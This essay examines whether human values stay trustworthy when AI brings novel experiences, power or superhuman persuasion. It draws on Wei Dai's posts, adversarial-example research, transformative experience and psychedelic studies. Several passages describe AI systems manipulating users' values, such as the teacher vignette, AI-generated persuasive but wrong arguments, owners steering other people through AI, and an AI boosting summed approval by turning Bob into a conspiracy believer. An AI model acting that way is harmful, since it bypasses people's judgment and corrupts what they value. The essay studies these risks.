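# Whether Human Values Can Be Trusted Under New Experiences, Power and Superhuman Persuasion

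## Where the worry comes from and the ideas it uses

Most plans for making advanced artificial intelligence safe give humans the final say on what it should do. The AI learns what people want, or what they would want after more thought, and acts on that. The worry is that these wants may be an unreliable guide. People form their values (the things they care about for their own sake and use to make judgments across many situations) in a fairly narrow range of conditions. An AI that gives them strange experiences, sudden power or unusually strong arguments could change those values for the worse, even while trying to help.

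Suppose a retired teacher asks an AI assistant to find out what she most wants from the rest of her life, and to help her get it. The assistant sincerely tries. It asks her hundreds of questions, which make her dwell on regrets she had seldom thought about. It arranges trips and pastimes to see which she enjoys, then offers more of her favorites. When she wonders aloud whether she owes her family so much of her time, it lays out the best arguments it can find, and she comes to think she doesn't. Two years later she rarely sees her old friends, spends most of the day in a simulated world built to her taste, and says she has never been happier. The assistant never lied to her, and she agreed to every step. But in trying to learn what she wanted, it partly shaped what she wants now. Her satisfaction isn't enough to show that the change was good, because the same process produced both.

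### Why so many proposals rest on human judgment

Nobody knows how to write down a complete list of what matters, and simple substitutes go wrong. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI trained to make people smile might end up covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. So designers have the machine learn from people instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat assistants, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. This method targets whatever people prefer, but preferences often differ from well-being. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists this gap among the problems that no refinement of current safety training will remove.

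Yudkowsky himself proposed that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, rather than at their present preferences. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called what Fred wants in this deeper sense his volition, and the process of working it out extrapolation. For humanity as a whole, the AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree.

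Yudkowsky next gave a harder example than the diamond. He imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asked what Fred would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. Different educations would produce different Freds, who would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might recognize none of them. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of this problem. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, "spread" is how unpredictable the wish is, and "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself. When these are high, the AI should give much more weight to a warning from the extrapolated person than to a positive instruction. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

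This sort of target is often called idealized reflection, meaning the thinking people would do if they had more knowledge, time and protection than they actually have. It takes place in a model, so nobody has to live through it. But the modeled Fred still learns, argues and changes, and something has to determine which lessons and conversations he goes through. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem and suggested that the extrapolation might leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash television.

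An AI is *aligned*, in the narrow sense that matters for the worry, if it tries to do what its users or overseers want, as the teacher's assistant does. An AI can be aligned in this sense even if it fails or if what those people want is not good.

### Two ways a trained system fails

The worry borrows two ideas from machine learning, and an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, illustrates both.

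*Distributional shift* happens when a system meets inputs unlike those that shaped it, so its past reliability is no longer good evidence that it will work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose habits, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor, and stresses that such bad decisions can come with no sign of error. The classifiers in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) recognized cows in alpine pastures but missed or mislabeled them on beaches, because they had relied partly on the background. In *WildIng* (2026), a model tuned on photographs of African wildlife identified 84.77% of animals correctly on African images and 16.17% on American ones. Adding text descriptions to the image data recovered some of this kind of loss, but larger and more general training hasn't eliminated the problem. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues,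 2026) tested ten models that handle both pictures and text on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and accuracy dropped notably for everyday objects that had an unusual form or sat at the edge of a scene.

An *adversarial example* is an input found by search that makes a system give a confident wrong answer. In the best-known case, described in the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too slight for the human eye to see.

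Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, $w^\top x$. If every input changes by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each change adds $\epsilon$ times the size of that weight. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. A modest color image has about 150,000 input values, so invisible changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the answer. Random noise of the same size does very little because its changes don't follow the signs of the weights and mostly cancel out.

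Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues found them close enough. They computed how the model's error responds to each pixel and pushed every pixel the harmful way:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the error the network was trained to reduce, $\theta$ its internal settings, $x$ the image and $y$ the right label. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on altered digits cut the error rate for that kind of network to 17.9%, but it still made its remaining mistakes with high confidence. The three researchers compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a facade, because they work on ordinary data but fail elsewhere.

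More than a decade of work has reduced the problem but not solved it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how much of the space of possible images a network confidently assigns to a single label. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% sure it was, for example, a cat. For small images made up of 3,072 values, the images the network labeled "cat" varied along roughly 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of one kind of object vary along about 20. Nearly all of these images are therefore ones no person would call a cat, and they fill so much of the space that any picture lies close to one of them.

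Classifiers hardened against attack do better, but they still make more mistakes when attacked. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, and a standard attack cut the strongest one's accuracy from 79.7% to 62.3%. They also used an image generator to search for pictures on which two hardened classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to judge the results. Each classifier matched human answers about half the time on pictures aimed at it. The design fixed the average at one half, because two classifiers that give opposite answers can't both agree with the same person. A better measure is how often people agreed with 17 other hardened models that played no part in the search. Those models matched people on 67.3% of judgments, while people agreed with each other on 81.3%.

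### Dai's two posts

In December 2018 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory, asked whether people might have the same weaknesses. He set out the worry in two posts, "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" (December 13) and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" (December 16). LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion has taken place, lists both in its *Human-AI Safety* index.

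The first post begins by suggesting that many AI safety problems have human counterparts. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* entry lists some in a table it labels speculative. The table pairs distributional shift with the mismatch between modern life and the conditions in which humans evolved, and reward hacking, where an AI collects its reward without doing the intended task, with drug addiction.

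Dai concluded that researchers should not start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to show that each more powerful AI, trained by humans and working alongside them, stays safe as well. If the human part of the system can fail, that reasoning starts from a false assumption. Designers also have an obligation to consider human failings because some designs put more strain on people than others and may make those failings worse. AI might also help with them, either by taking over some power from people who would use it badly or by supporting the checks people already have, such as moral and philosophical reflection. Dai also raised the possibility of an AI that ultimately answers to idealized humans living in a safe setting.

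The third idea is uneven progress. Dai argued that several approaches to alignment would mostly speed up work that resembles the easier classes of computational problem, such as those where a proposed answer is quick to check. Philosophy may not resemble these problems, in which case people could acquire new technologies much faster than they learn what to do with them.

"Two Neglected Problems" describes how the damage might happen. The first problem is unintended corruption by aligned AI, which could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It could also put them in situations so novel that their values no longer apply or produce essentially random answers. In a later discussion, Dai gives the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if the player saves the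 game first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are running on other machines? People's gut feelings weren't formed on questions like these, and always keeping the game running isn't a safe default either, since it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

Then there are options that some part of human motivation can't resist, like stronger versions of video game and social media addiction. Fourth, an AI trying to help might try to work out what people most want by looking for whatever they respond to most strongly. This is in effect a search for adversarial examples, with a person's values in place of the classifier. Finally, an AI could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because someone asked for them. Dai granted that some of this would happen without AI, since new technology always brings new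 temptations, but expected AI to speed up the temptations more than the understanding needed to handle them.

Dai drew the link to machine learning cautiously, saying there seemed to be no reason *not* to expect human values to have similar problems. This presumes the similarity rather than demonstrating it, and critics dispute how far the comparison holds, partly because people can stop and reason about their own reactions.

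The second problem is deliberate manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's judgment. In a world with many AIs serving different owners, each owner has a reason to use AI to shift other people's values in that owner's favor, even when those people lose more than the owner gains. Dai thought manipulating people would be easier than defending them, because a manipulator can check whether the target has been persuaded. People who are unsure of their values, and so want to stay open to argument, would be more exposed than people with simple, fixed values.

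The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related point about measurement in *What failure looks like*. An AI can learn by trial and error to get Bob to vote for Alice, since the vote is easy to observe. It can't as easily learn this way to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether it has succeeded. Christiano saw the same difference between persuading people and helping them figure out what is true, and thanked Dai for making this second example clear.

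### How the concern has fared

Dai returned to the subject in "Morality is Scary" (2021) and "A broad basin of attraction around human values?" (2022), but few others made it their main concern. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page is a stub, and Dai wrote all four posts at the top of its list.

Parts of the idea have also appeared in academic work. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, cites the risk that autonomous agents will change people's values, or entrench outdated ones, as one motive for alignment research. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that people are likely to trust a better-aligned assistant more, which gives it more influence over what they value. This fits the teacher's case well. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants on avoiding value manipulation. It deducts five points for pressing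 users to abandon a value they have stated and three for subtler steering, such as unrequested counterarguments. A frank friend might lose points on this scale too, which suggests how hard it is to separate manipulation from honest disagreement.

*Problems I've tried to legibilize*, from 2025, collects problems that Dai thought AI researchers and policymakers still found hard to see. Its branch on human-AI safety lists distributional shift as a source of human failings, with two entries beneath it: power that corrupts "or reveals", and manipulation of people by AI, intended or not. "Or reveals" allows for the possibility that power exposes bad values a person had all along. The branch has also grown to include conflicts between people's values, the pursuit of status, and the possibility that much of morality is a by-product of status games. Extrapolated volition is listed separately, among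 alignment ideas that have their own problems. Dai admitted feeling somewhat hopeless about making these problems clear to the people who matter, and wondered whether future AI advisers might understand them sooner.

An account of what separates corruption from ordinary change comes first, because any test of these routes needs one. The routes then follow: psychedelic, mystical and conversion experiences; drugs, injury and stimulation that act directly on the brain; the influence of circumstances on conduct; power; sudden wealth and lasting abundance; temptations engineered to hold attention; arguments from AI that change people's views; and the ways a well-meaning AI could lead human reflection astray.

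## What it means for values to be corrupted

Dai's two posts list dangers but don't arrange them into a single argument. The steps below are a reconstruction from those posts and Dai's replies to critics.

1. People form their values in a narrow range of conditions.
2. Outside that range, their judgments about what matters are unreliable.
3. AI will push people outside the range quickly, even when it is trying to help them.
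4. People have no dependable alarm that goes off when they leave the range.
5. So an AI that simply follows people's reactions isn't enough to protect their values.

Research on how people come to want things partly supports the first premise. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that the conditions people live through when young shape their core values, so a society's values shift as new generations replace old ones. But they also sort wants into four layers (passing urges, practical goals, commitments about identity, and abstract values) and report that all four change. Unlike an image classifier, which usually stops learning before anyone uses it, people keep learning. New conditions might therefore do little harm if they arrived slowly enough for people to adjust, which makes the word "quickly" in the third premise more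 important.

The second premise may overstate how reliably people judge in ordinary life. In work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favored a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rates than when they heard its death rates, although the odds were identical. An opinion about one treatment isn't a value, and deeper commitments may be steadier, but the result suggests that people judge even some ordinary questions unreliably.

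### How far the comparison with machine learning holds

In the comments under the second post, Dai described having previously thought of human failings as something like software bugs, which cause bad behavior only in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning suggested instead that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, surrounded by a lot of bad behavior. Engineers can patch a few bugs, but if the second picture is right, moving people a long way in almost any direction is dangerous.

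Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the comparison was weaker than it looked. Shah agreed that people's intuitive value judgments would go badly wrong outside present conditions, but argued that people can also reason explicitly and keep track of what they do and don't know. This should let them notice when they face the human version of an adversarial example. Shah added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the ones in which humans evolved. Classifiers fail on images much closer to the ones they were trained on, such as the altered panda picture, which looks the same as the original to a person.

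Shah's reply disputes the fourth premise and leaves the second unchallenged for intuition. On this view, explicit reasoning would warn us that something had gone wrong. Explicit reasoning has an impressive record, but much of it comes from fields such as engineering, where mistakes soon have visible results, such as a collapsed bridge. A mistaken moral theory can go uncorrected for centuries.

Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answers, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But Dai thought it could still be wrong very often in the short and medium run, and that perhaps only a small share of people would ever get there. Explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples too, such as the persuasive but wrong arguments Dai had already warned about. In Dai's account, intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and people feel confused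 when the two disagree. The check fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or when people are so confident in one that they ignore the other. Even when it works, a confused person may not know what the safe choice is. Dai thought this check often protects people from other people, with Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible exceptions, but doubted that it would hold against a more powerful search for weak points.

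Dai then asked whether anyone had tried the same approach with machines, by having different kinds of system check each other. Shah had heard from colleagues that adversarial examples tend to carry over from one deep network to another, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. Some quite different methods, which label an image by comparing it with similar stored examples, seemed harder to fool. The analogy to humans is loose, but it suggests that a second judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Intuition and reasoning may make many of the same mistakes, because they share a brain, an upbringing and often a motive.

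Another critic pointed out that there are many people and that they keep each other in check. That check is weaker if they have all used the same persuasive assistant for years than if their influences vary, and Dai had warned elsewhere that everyone might be corrupted in the same direction.

Paul Christiano raised a different doubt. He accepted that some inputs make people behave badly by the standards they would endorse on reflection, but he asked what the comparison with classifiers added, because the details of the problem and the available remedies look quite different in the two cases. The standard remedy for classifiers, training on altered images, supports his point. It requires the right label for each image, which people can supply because they can recognize a panda, but nobody has a comparable set of right answers for what a person should value.

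So the comparison is a good reason to suspect trouble, but it doesn't show how much to expect. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is about the motives of AI systems, but it notes that image models can be open to adversarial examples and still be reliable enough for their work. The same could be true of people, as long as nobody is searching hard for the inputs that fool them. The danger in the third premise is that AI would do that searching, on purpose or by accident.

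### Whether a person's own values can be wrong

A commenter on Dai's post raised the more basic question of what it would mean for human values to be wrong. A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong because we can compare its answer with a fact about the animal, or at least with a human judgment. Human values seem to have no such outside check. If an AI is supposed to serve a person's values, those values are the standard, and it's hard to see how they could fail to match themselves. They might fail to match an objective morality, if there is one, but then designers should aim the AI at that morality instead of the person's values.

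Dai had no formal answer but offered an intuitive one. If a person's values give more or less random results in strange situations, it seems wrong to treat those results as what the person really values. The commenter compared this to what mathematicians call a partial function, a rule that gives an answer for some inputs and none for others. Write $X$ for all possible situations and $D$ for the part of $X$ where a person's values give meaningful answers:

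$$v : D \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad D \subset X$$

To score a situation outside $D$, an AI has to extend $v$ somehow, and many different extensions agree on every familiar situation. If the AI then looks for the highest-scoring situation in $X$, it may well settle on a strange one that scores high by luck and that the person's real values don't cover.

The commenter also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, rather than to rank them at random. If someone later persuaded them to rank one above the other, that would seem more like learning facts than changing values. They also questioned whether anyone could call a random ranking wrong if a person's values did lead them to rank alien situations that way.

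Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. Values about familiar situations that people learn as children, or values with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value that someone holds because a cosmic ray struck their brain. A value extended at random to unfamiliar situations seems more like the one caused by the cosmic ray. People could then use philosophical reasoning to extend the less arbitrary values, or to find out whether an objective morality exists. Dai also suggested that values apply to people's mental pictures of the world rather than to the world directly, so a person who can't picture a situation can't evaluate it. Ineffective charities may already exploit this by appealing to whatever part of the mind estimates how much good a gift will do.

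The charity case is the easiest one for Dai, because a donor who wanted to help and didn't was wrong by her own standards. Cases that involve no mistake of fact are harder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two ways that preferences change. When people change their minds through learning or reasoning, their later preferences are better informed, and an AI can aim at those. In what the paper calls genuine value change, which can come about through drift, an act of will or a transforming experience, the later preferences are in no sense more informed or rational than the earlier ones. Dai's reply helps in such cases only if some of a person's values are well enough grounded to judge the rest. Most people plausibly have such values, but two people, or one person at two ages, might not pick the same ones.

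Another commenter argued that if human values misfire in situations that nobody could ever identify, the problem is hopeless, because solving it would mean identifying those situations. In the commenter's view, if people can identify them, as they can with social media addiction, then their complete values never really misfire, and neither will the values of an AI that models people accurately.

The dilemma leaves out most of the interesting cases. A person might recognize a corruption of her own values only after ten years, when it is too late to undo. Her sister might see it when she can't, or researchers might find it by comparing thousands of people. Recognizing a corruption also doesn't end it, just as many people know they are addicted and remain so. A corruption is both harmful and worth working on if people could detect it only with more time, distance or help than they have when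 it matters.

### Approval before and after

Corruption is a change in values that there is good reason to reject as a change for the worse, judged either by the person or by some more reliable standard. An obvious test is to ask the person, but we have to choose whether to ask before or after the change.

The two answers can conflict, and neither is clearly better. L. A. Paul, in *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have taken it, and they tell you that life now has a meaning it never had before and that they would never go back. They can't explain why, because you have to be a vampire to know what it's like. For the same reason, you can't judge the new life until after the bite, when you would be judging it with a vampire's preferences. Your friends already judge it that way, so Paul thinks it would be suspect to rely on their word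 alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches them what something is like and they couldn't have learned this any other way, and *personally* transformative if it changes their core preferences, goals or way of life. Paul's example of an experience that is only epistemically transformative is tasting durian, a pungent fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. Becoming a parent can be transformative in both ways, and so can getting a cochlear implant for someone who was born deaf and has built a life in the Deaf community. The encyclopedia also lists religious conversion as a transformative experience.

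Some critics think Paul exaggerates how little people know beforehand. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling teaches a person something about parenthood. Others imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the contents. A person could sensibly decide to look without knowing what it would be like, because looking doesn't change what a person counts as enjoyable. If it did, the favorable reports would be as hard to interpret as the vampires' reports.

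Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned the conflict into a small calculation. An AI can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. The ordinary Bob scores exposure at −100, and Bob the believer scores it at +100. Suppose the AI adds up Bob's approval as he feels it at each step. If it exposes him at every one of $H$ steps, the total is

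$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

and this beats leaving him alone whenever $H$ is greater than 2. The first Bob's objection counts once, and the second Bob's gratitude counts at every later step. Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but it has its own cost. If Bob is already a believer when the AI first meets him, the AI will go on feeding him conspiracy theories forever.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. Each one either encouraged influence that people might well reject or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many settings. They also noticed that a different story with the same numbers could make the influence look good. If the example involved music lessons for a reluctant child instead of the conspiracy theories, many people would side with the later self.

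One compromise, suggested by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is to treat a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group and give each a weight in the decision. Paul objects that this makes a person's future self a third party. It also has a drawback for detecting corruption, because the corrupted self is given weight too. Paul's own solution, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, is to choose such experiences for the value of discovering what they are like, whether or not they turn out well. That may be a good way to decide about parenthood, but it can't identify a change for the worse, since every change offers something to discover.

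### Looking at how the change happened

The scores alone can't distinguish Bob's conspiracy theories from the child's music lessons, so the difference must lie partly in what is being taught and how. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about moral judgments that shift over time. An AI should take account of some of these shifts and might rightly ignore others, and its designers need to know what caused the shifts to tell them apart.

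One test for corruption is whether the person approves of the process that changed their values once they understand it. A woman who discovers that her new enthusiasm came from a hidden advertising campaign may drop it, or she may keep it and still resent the campaign. Kanwal and Tran propose a similar standard, that changes in values should be reflectively endorsed and bounded against manipulation. Asking about the process is better than asking only whether people approve of their new values, because they can like those values and still object to how they acquired them. The test's weakness is that the changed person is the one judging, and a thorough enough change would also make them approve of the process.

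Another test is whether the opposite influence would have produced the opposite view. If a technique can make people believe either side equally well, then the fact that it made someone believe one side is no reason to think that side is right. In terms of probability, the question is how far this ratio is from 1, where $V$ is the new value:

$$\frac{P(\text{person adopts } V \mid V \text{ is well grounded})}{P(\text{person adopts } V \mid V \text{ is not})}$$

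The ratio should be well above 1 for a careful discussion and close to 1 for flattery. One experiment on AI persuasion moved people's moral judgments in both directions, so the worry isn't hypothetical. Unlike the other tests, this one doesn't need the changed person's opinion, but someone has to try the opposite influence on other people, or at least make an honest guess at the result.

### Hitchens and the cult recruit

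In the 2018 discussion, Shah cited the journalist Christopher Hitchens as an example of someone who learned from experience something he had not learned by thinking. In the usual story, Hitchens thought that waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's face to make him feel he is drowning, wasn't bad enough to be torture. He then volunteered to undergo it for *Vanity Fair* and changed his mind. The ACLU's *Christopher Hitchens Admits Waterboarding Is Torture* (2008) gives this account but no source for his earlier opinion.

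The evidence for that earlier opinion is thin. *Did Christopher Hitchens change his mind about waterboarding?* traces it mainly to one article in which he called an interrogation that included waterboarding "rough", and another in which he strongly opposed torture. Together they suggest that he did not consider such an interrogation torture. Malcolm Nance, a military officer who had argued with him about it, also remembered a change of mind. The post concludes that the story is probably true, though perhaps with less conviction on Hitchens's part than people usually assume. If so, his opposition to torture stayed the same, and he changed his mind only about whether waterboarding was torture.

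He passes the first test easily. *How bad is waterboarding?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that he decided undergoing it was the best way to form an opinion. He knew what the process was, nobody had disguised its purpose, and he stood by the result afterward in print. His verdict carries more weight because he gave it later. He said you can't think about anything else during the procedure, so a judgment made then would be worth little.

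The result of the last test is more mixed. If waterboarding had been mild, Hitchens would presumably have said so, so his conclusion depended on what it is really like. But a day with the survivors of a bombing might have pushed him just as forcefully toward supporting harsher interrogation. His ordeal was therefore good evidence about how severe the practice is, but much weaker evidence about whether a government could ever be justified in using it.

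Suppose a student goes on a weekend retreat with a religious group. The leaders keep her awake, take her phone, praise her constantly and have her confess her failings to strangers. A month later she has given the group her savings and stopped speaking to her family, and she says she has found the meaning of life.

The student's disapproval beforehand can't show whether her values were corrupted. She would have been appalled if someone had described this outcome to her in advance. But Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted the early Christians before he became the apostle Paul, would also have been appalled by his future conversion, and Christians don't think it was a corruption. The student's joy afterward can't answer the question either, because it sounds just like the vampires' joy.

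A new member's view of the retreat depends on when she is asked. Beforehand, she would have rejected the sleepless nights as a trick. A month later, she may call them the only way to break through her pride. Asking her again after some rest and a few weeks with her old friends would help. But if she has left the group by then, she has been through another change, and her family may have put pressure on her too.

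The clearest test is whether the opposite influence would have worked just as well. A rival group using the same methods would probably have made the convert just as devoted to its own doctrine, so her conversion is no evidence for the doctrine she now believes. That doctrine may still be true. A child who grows up among kind people learns to value kindness, and might have learned cruelty in a cruel home, but few people would call the child's kindness corrupt. When a value fails this test, there is one less reason to trust it, but there may be others. Cases like the child's support critics who say that Dai's argument would condemn all moral change.

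## Psychedelic, mystical and conversion experiences

In the usual telling, Saul's conversion took a few moments on the road to Damascus. If one experience can change what a person lives for, values may be easier to overturn than years of steady behavior would suggest. A mystical vision or a strong dose of a psychedelic, such as LSD or psilocybin (the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms"), takes a healthy person about as far from ordinary life as anything can in a few hours. Psychologists have tried to find out how much these experiences change people, and whether the people who have them learn something or only feel that they have.

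### James on mysticism and conversion

The American psychologist William James gave the classic description of mystical states in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He described them as hard to put into words and short-lived, and said that they feel like knowledge and make people feel that a power outside them has taken over. *Knowing and being known*, an article on psychedelic therapy, quotes his observation that such states usually carry "a curious sense of authority" after they end.

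James thought that people were entitled to trust their own mystical experiences, but that nobody else had a duty to believe them. He also noticed that some delusions of the mentally ill come with the same feeling of deep importance, so the feeling alone can't show that a claim is true. James wanted people to test mystical claims as they would any others.

William James described conversion as a change in which religious ideas move from the edge of a person's mind to the center and become the main source of their energy and aims. He suspected that many sudden conversions had been building up for a long time outside awareness, in which case the dramatic moment finishes the change rather than causing it. His only figures on how long conversions last came from the psychologist Edwin Starbuck and covered a hundred church members. Nearly all had lost some of their fervor, but only six had changed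 their faith. James added that converts as a group were hard to tell apart from other people.

### The psilocybin trials

Researchers can plan when to give someone psilocybin, which they can't do with a spontaneous vision like Paul's on the road to Damascus. In 1962 Walter Pahnke, a graduate student at Harvard, gave twenty divinity students either psilocybin or a placebo while they listened to a Good Friday sermon. His study led to a questionnaire with categories much like James's, and *Secular Mysticism* notes that clinical trials still use versions of it.

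In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a more careful trial, whose design Schmid and Liechti (2018) describe in *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*. Thirty volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen received psilocybin in one session and methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, in another. Two months later they credited the psilocybin with lasting improvements in their attitudes and behavior, and people who knew them reported similar changes. At 14 months, 67% still ranked the psilocybin experience among the five most spiritually significant of their lives. But among the researchers' measures of personality, mood, quality of life and spirituality, only a scale of mystical experience differed from screening, according to Blossom's *Mystical-type experiences occasioned by psilocybin mediate the attribution of personal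 meaning*, a summary of the follow-up.

These volunteers had good reason to expect something profound. Staff spent eight hours preparing each of them and said the session could increase their awareness and insight. All already took part in religious or spiritual activities, more than half of them daily.

Griffiths's group later studied people whose work involves thinking about their values. In *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy*, Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues (2025) recruited clergy from several major religions who had never taken a psychedelic. They randomly assigned 13 to two early psilocybin sessions and 16 to a waiting list, and compared the groups six months after screening. The clergy who had taken psilocybin reported greater improvements in their religious practices, their attitudes about their religion and their effectiveness as leaders.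 Twenty-four people eventually completed both sessions. Sixteen months after the second one, 96% of them ranked at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives, and 42% called one the most profound.

The results are striking, but the design is weak because people on the waiting list knew they hadn't had the drug, and the clergy rated themselves. The recruiting advertisement, which Pollan quotes in *This is Your Priest on Drugs*, asked for clergy with "an interest in further exploring and developing their spiritual lives". An ethics audit at Johns Hopkins found that two people, one of them a funder, had worked on the study without approval. Another funder had led the qualitative analysis, and the ethics board didn't know that this person was a funder.

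Ratings are much lower outside the laboratory. *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health* surveyed people who took psilocybin on their own. Two to three months later, 32% placed the experience among their ten most spiritually significant. Many had taken psychedelics before, and doses varied, so expectation doesn't explain the whole gap. In any case, a meaningful experience needn't change anyone's values. A father may call his daughter's birth the most meaningful day of his life and still care about the same things as before, including her.

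### Beliefs about God, reality and politics

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people before and after they attended psychedelic ceremonies. They asked, for example, whether the mind is purely a product of the brain and whether other realms exist. Average answers moved away from materialism, the view that everything is physical, by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. Among first-time users the shifts were 0.53 and 0.73. More than 800 people answered the questionnaire at some point, but the before-and-after comparison includes 122.

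Timmermann and colleagues also put some of the questions to patients in a depression trial that gave 30 people psilocybin and 29 people escitalopram, a common antidepressant. Only the psilocybin group's answers shifted significantly. The difference between the groups was significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for change in a single direction, but would not have been significant on the more usual two-tailed test.

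Other people seem to have influenced the changes in belief too. Participants' beliefs shifted more when they had felt emotionally in tune with others at the ceremony, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they generally went along with their peers. This is a reason to doubt whether the new beliefs reflect insight, since feeling close to a group is little evidence about whether the mind is physical.

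A larger study found almost no change in religious belief. In *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, Nayak, White and colleagues (2024) followed 657 people who planned to take psilocybin, recruited through advertisements that didn't mention beliefs. Nonbelievers made up 24.4% of the group beforehand and 25.4% two to three months afterward, while believers went from 46.1% to 46.6%. Views on materialism also barely changed. People did become somewhat more inclined to think that animals, plants and fungi are conscious. For example, on a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement that some insects have conscious experience rose from 0.85 to 1.38.

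An earlier survey by some of the same researchers, advertised as a study of belief change, asked people to look back on a psychedelic experience. In it, 36% said they had been nonbelievers before the experience and 13% said they were afterward. The drop may partly reflect who volunteered, but Nayak and colleagues also found a sign of faulty memory. People in the earlier survey remembered attributing less consciousness to other things before their experience than the new participants did before taking psilocybin, while the two groups' ratings afterward were similar. People may remember their former selves as more skeptical than they were, and converts could easily make the same mistake when they describe their conversions.

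The new study is also limited, because most of the nearly 8,000 people who answered at the start dropped out and there was no comparison group. Most participants had used psychedelics before, so any large change might already have happened. In an exploratory analysis, first-time users became less materialist, though not more likely to call themselves believers. The study is good evidence against mass conversion in ordinary use, but a first ceremony among committed believers could still have a large effect.

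Evidence on political views has followed a similar course. Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018), in *Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin*, studied seven patients with treatment-resistant depression. A week after their second dose of psilocybin, their average score for authoritarian views had fallen from 2.89 to 2.43 on a five-point scale. Seven healthy people who did not take the drug showed no significant change. But everyone knew who had taken it, and the patients' drop was significant only on a one-tailed test. The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly at any stage.

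Both researchers later joined a team that checked the result. Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, found no significant change in authoritarian attitudes in three studies: an online study with 269 people at the two-week follow-up, a study of 28 healthy volunteers, and the trial comparing psilocybin with escitalopram. Most participants started with low scores that had little room to fall, so the studies provide little evidence about how psychedelics would affect people with strongly authoritarian views.

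### Personality, priorities and conduct

Openness, one of the five broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality, covers curiosity, imagination and interest in new ideas. Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported in 2011 that psilocybin could raise it, which was surprising because adult personality is usually fairly stable. They analyzed data from 52 healthy people who had never used psychedelics and who took part in up to four sessions. *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* reports that the participants' openness was higher one to two months later and again at 14 months. According to *MDLSD*, a plan for a later LSD trial, the increase lasted more than a year in people who had had a mystical experience.

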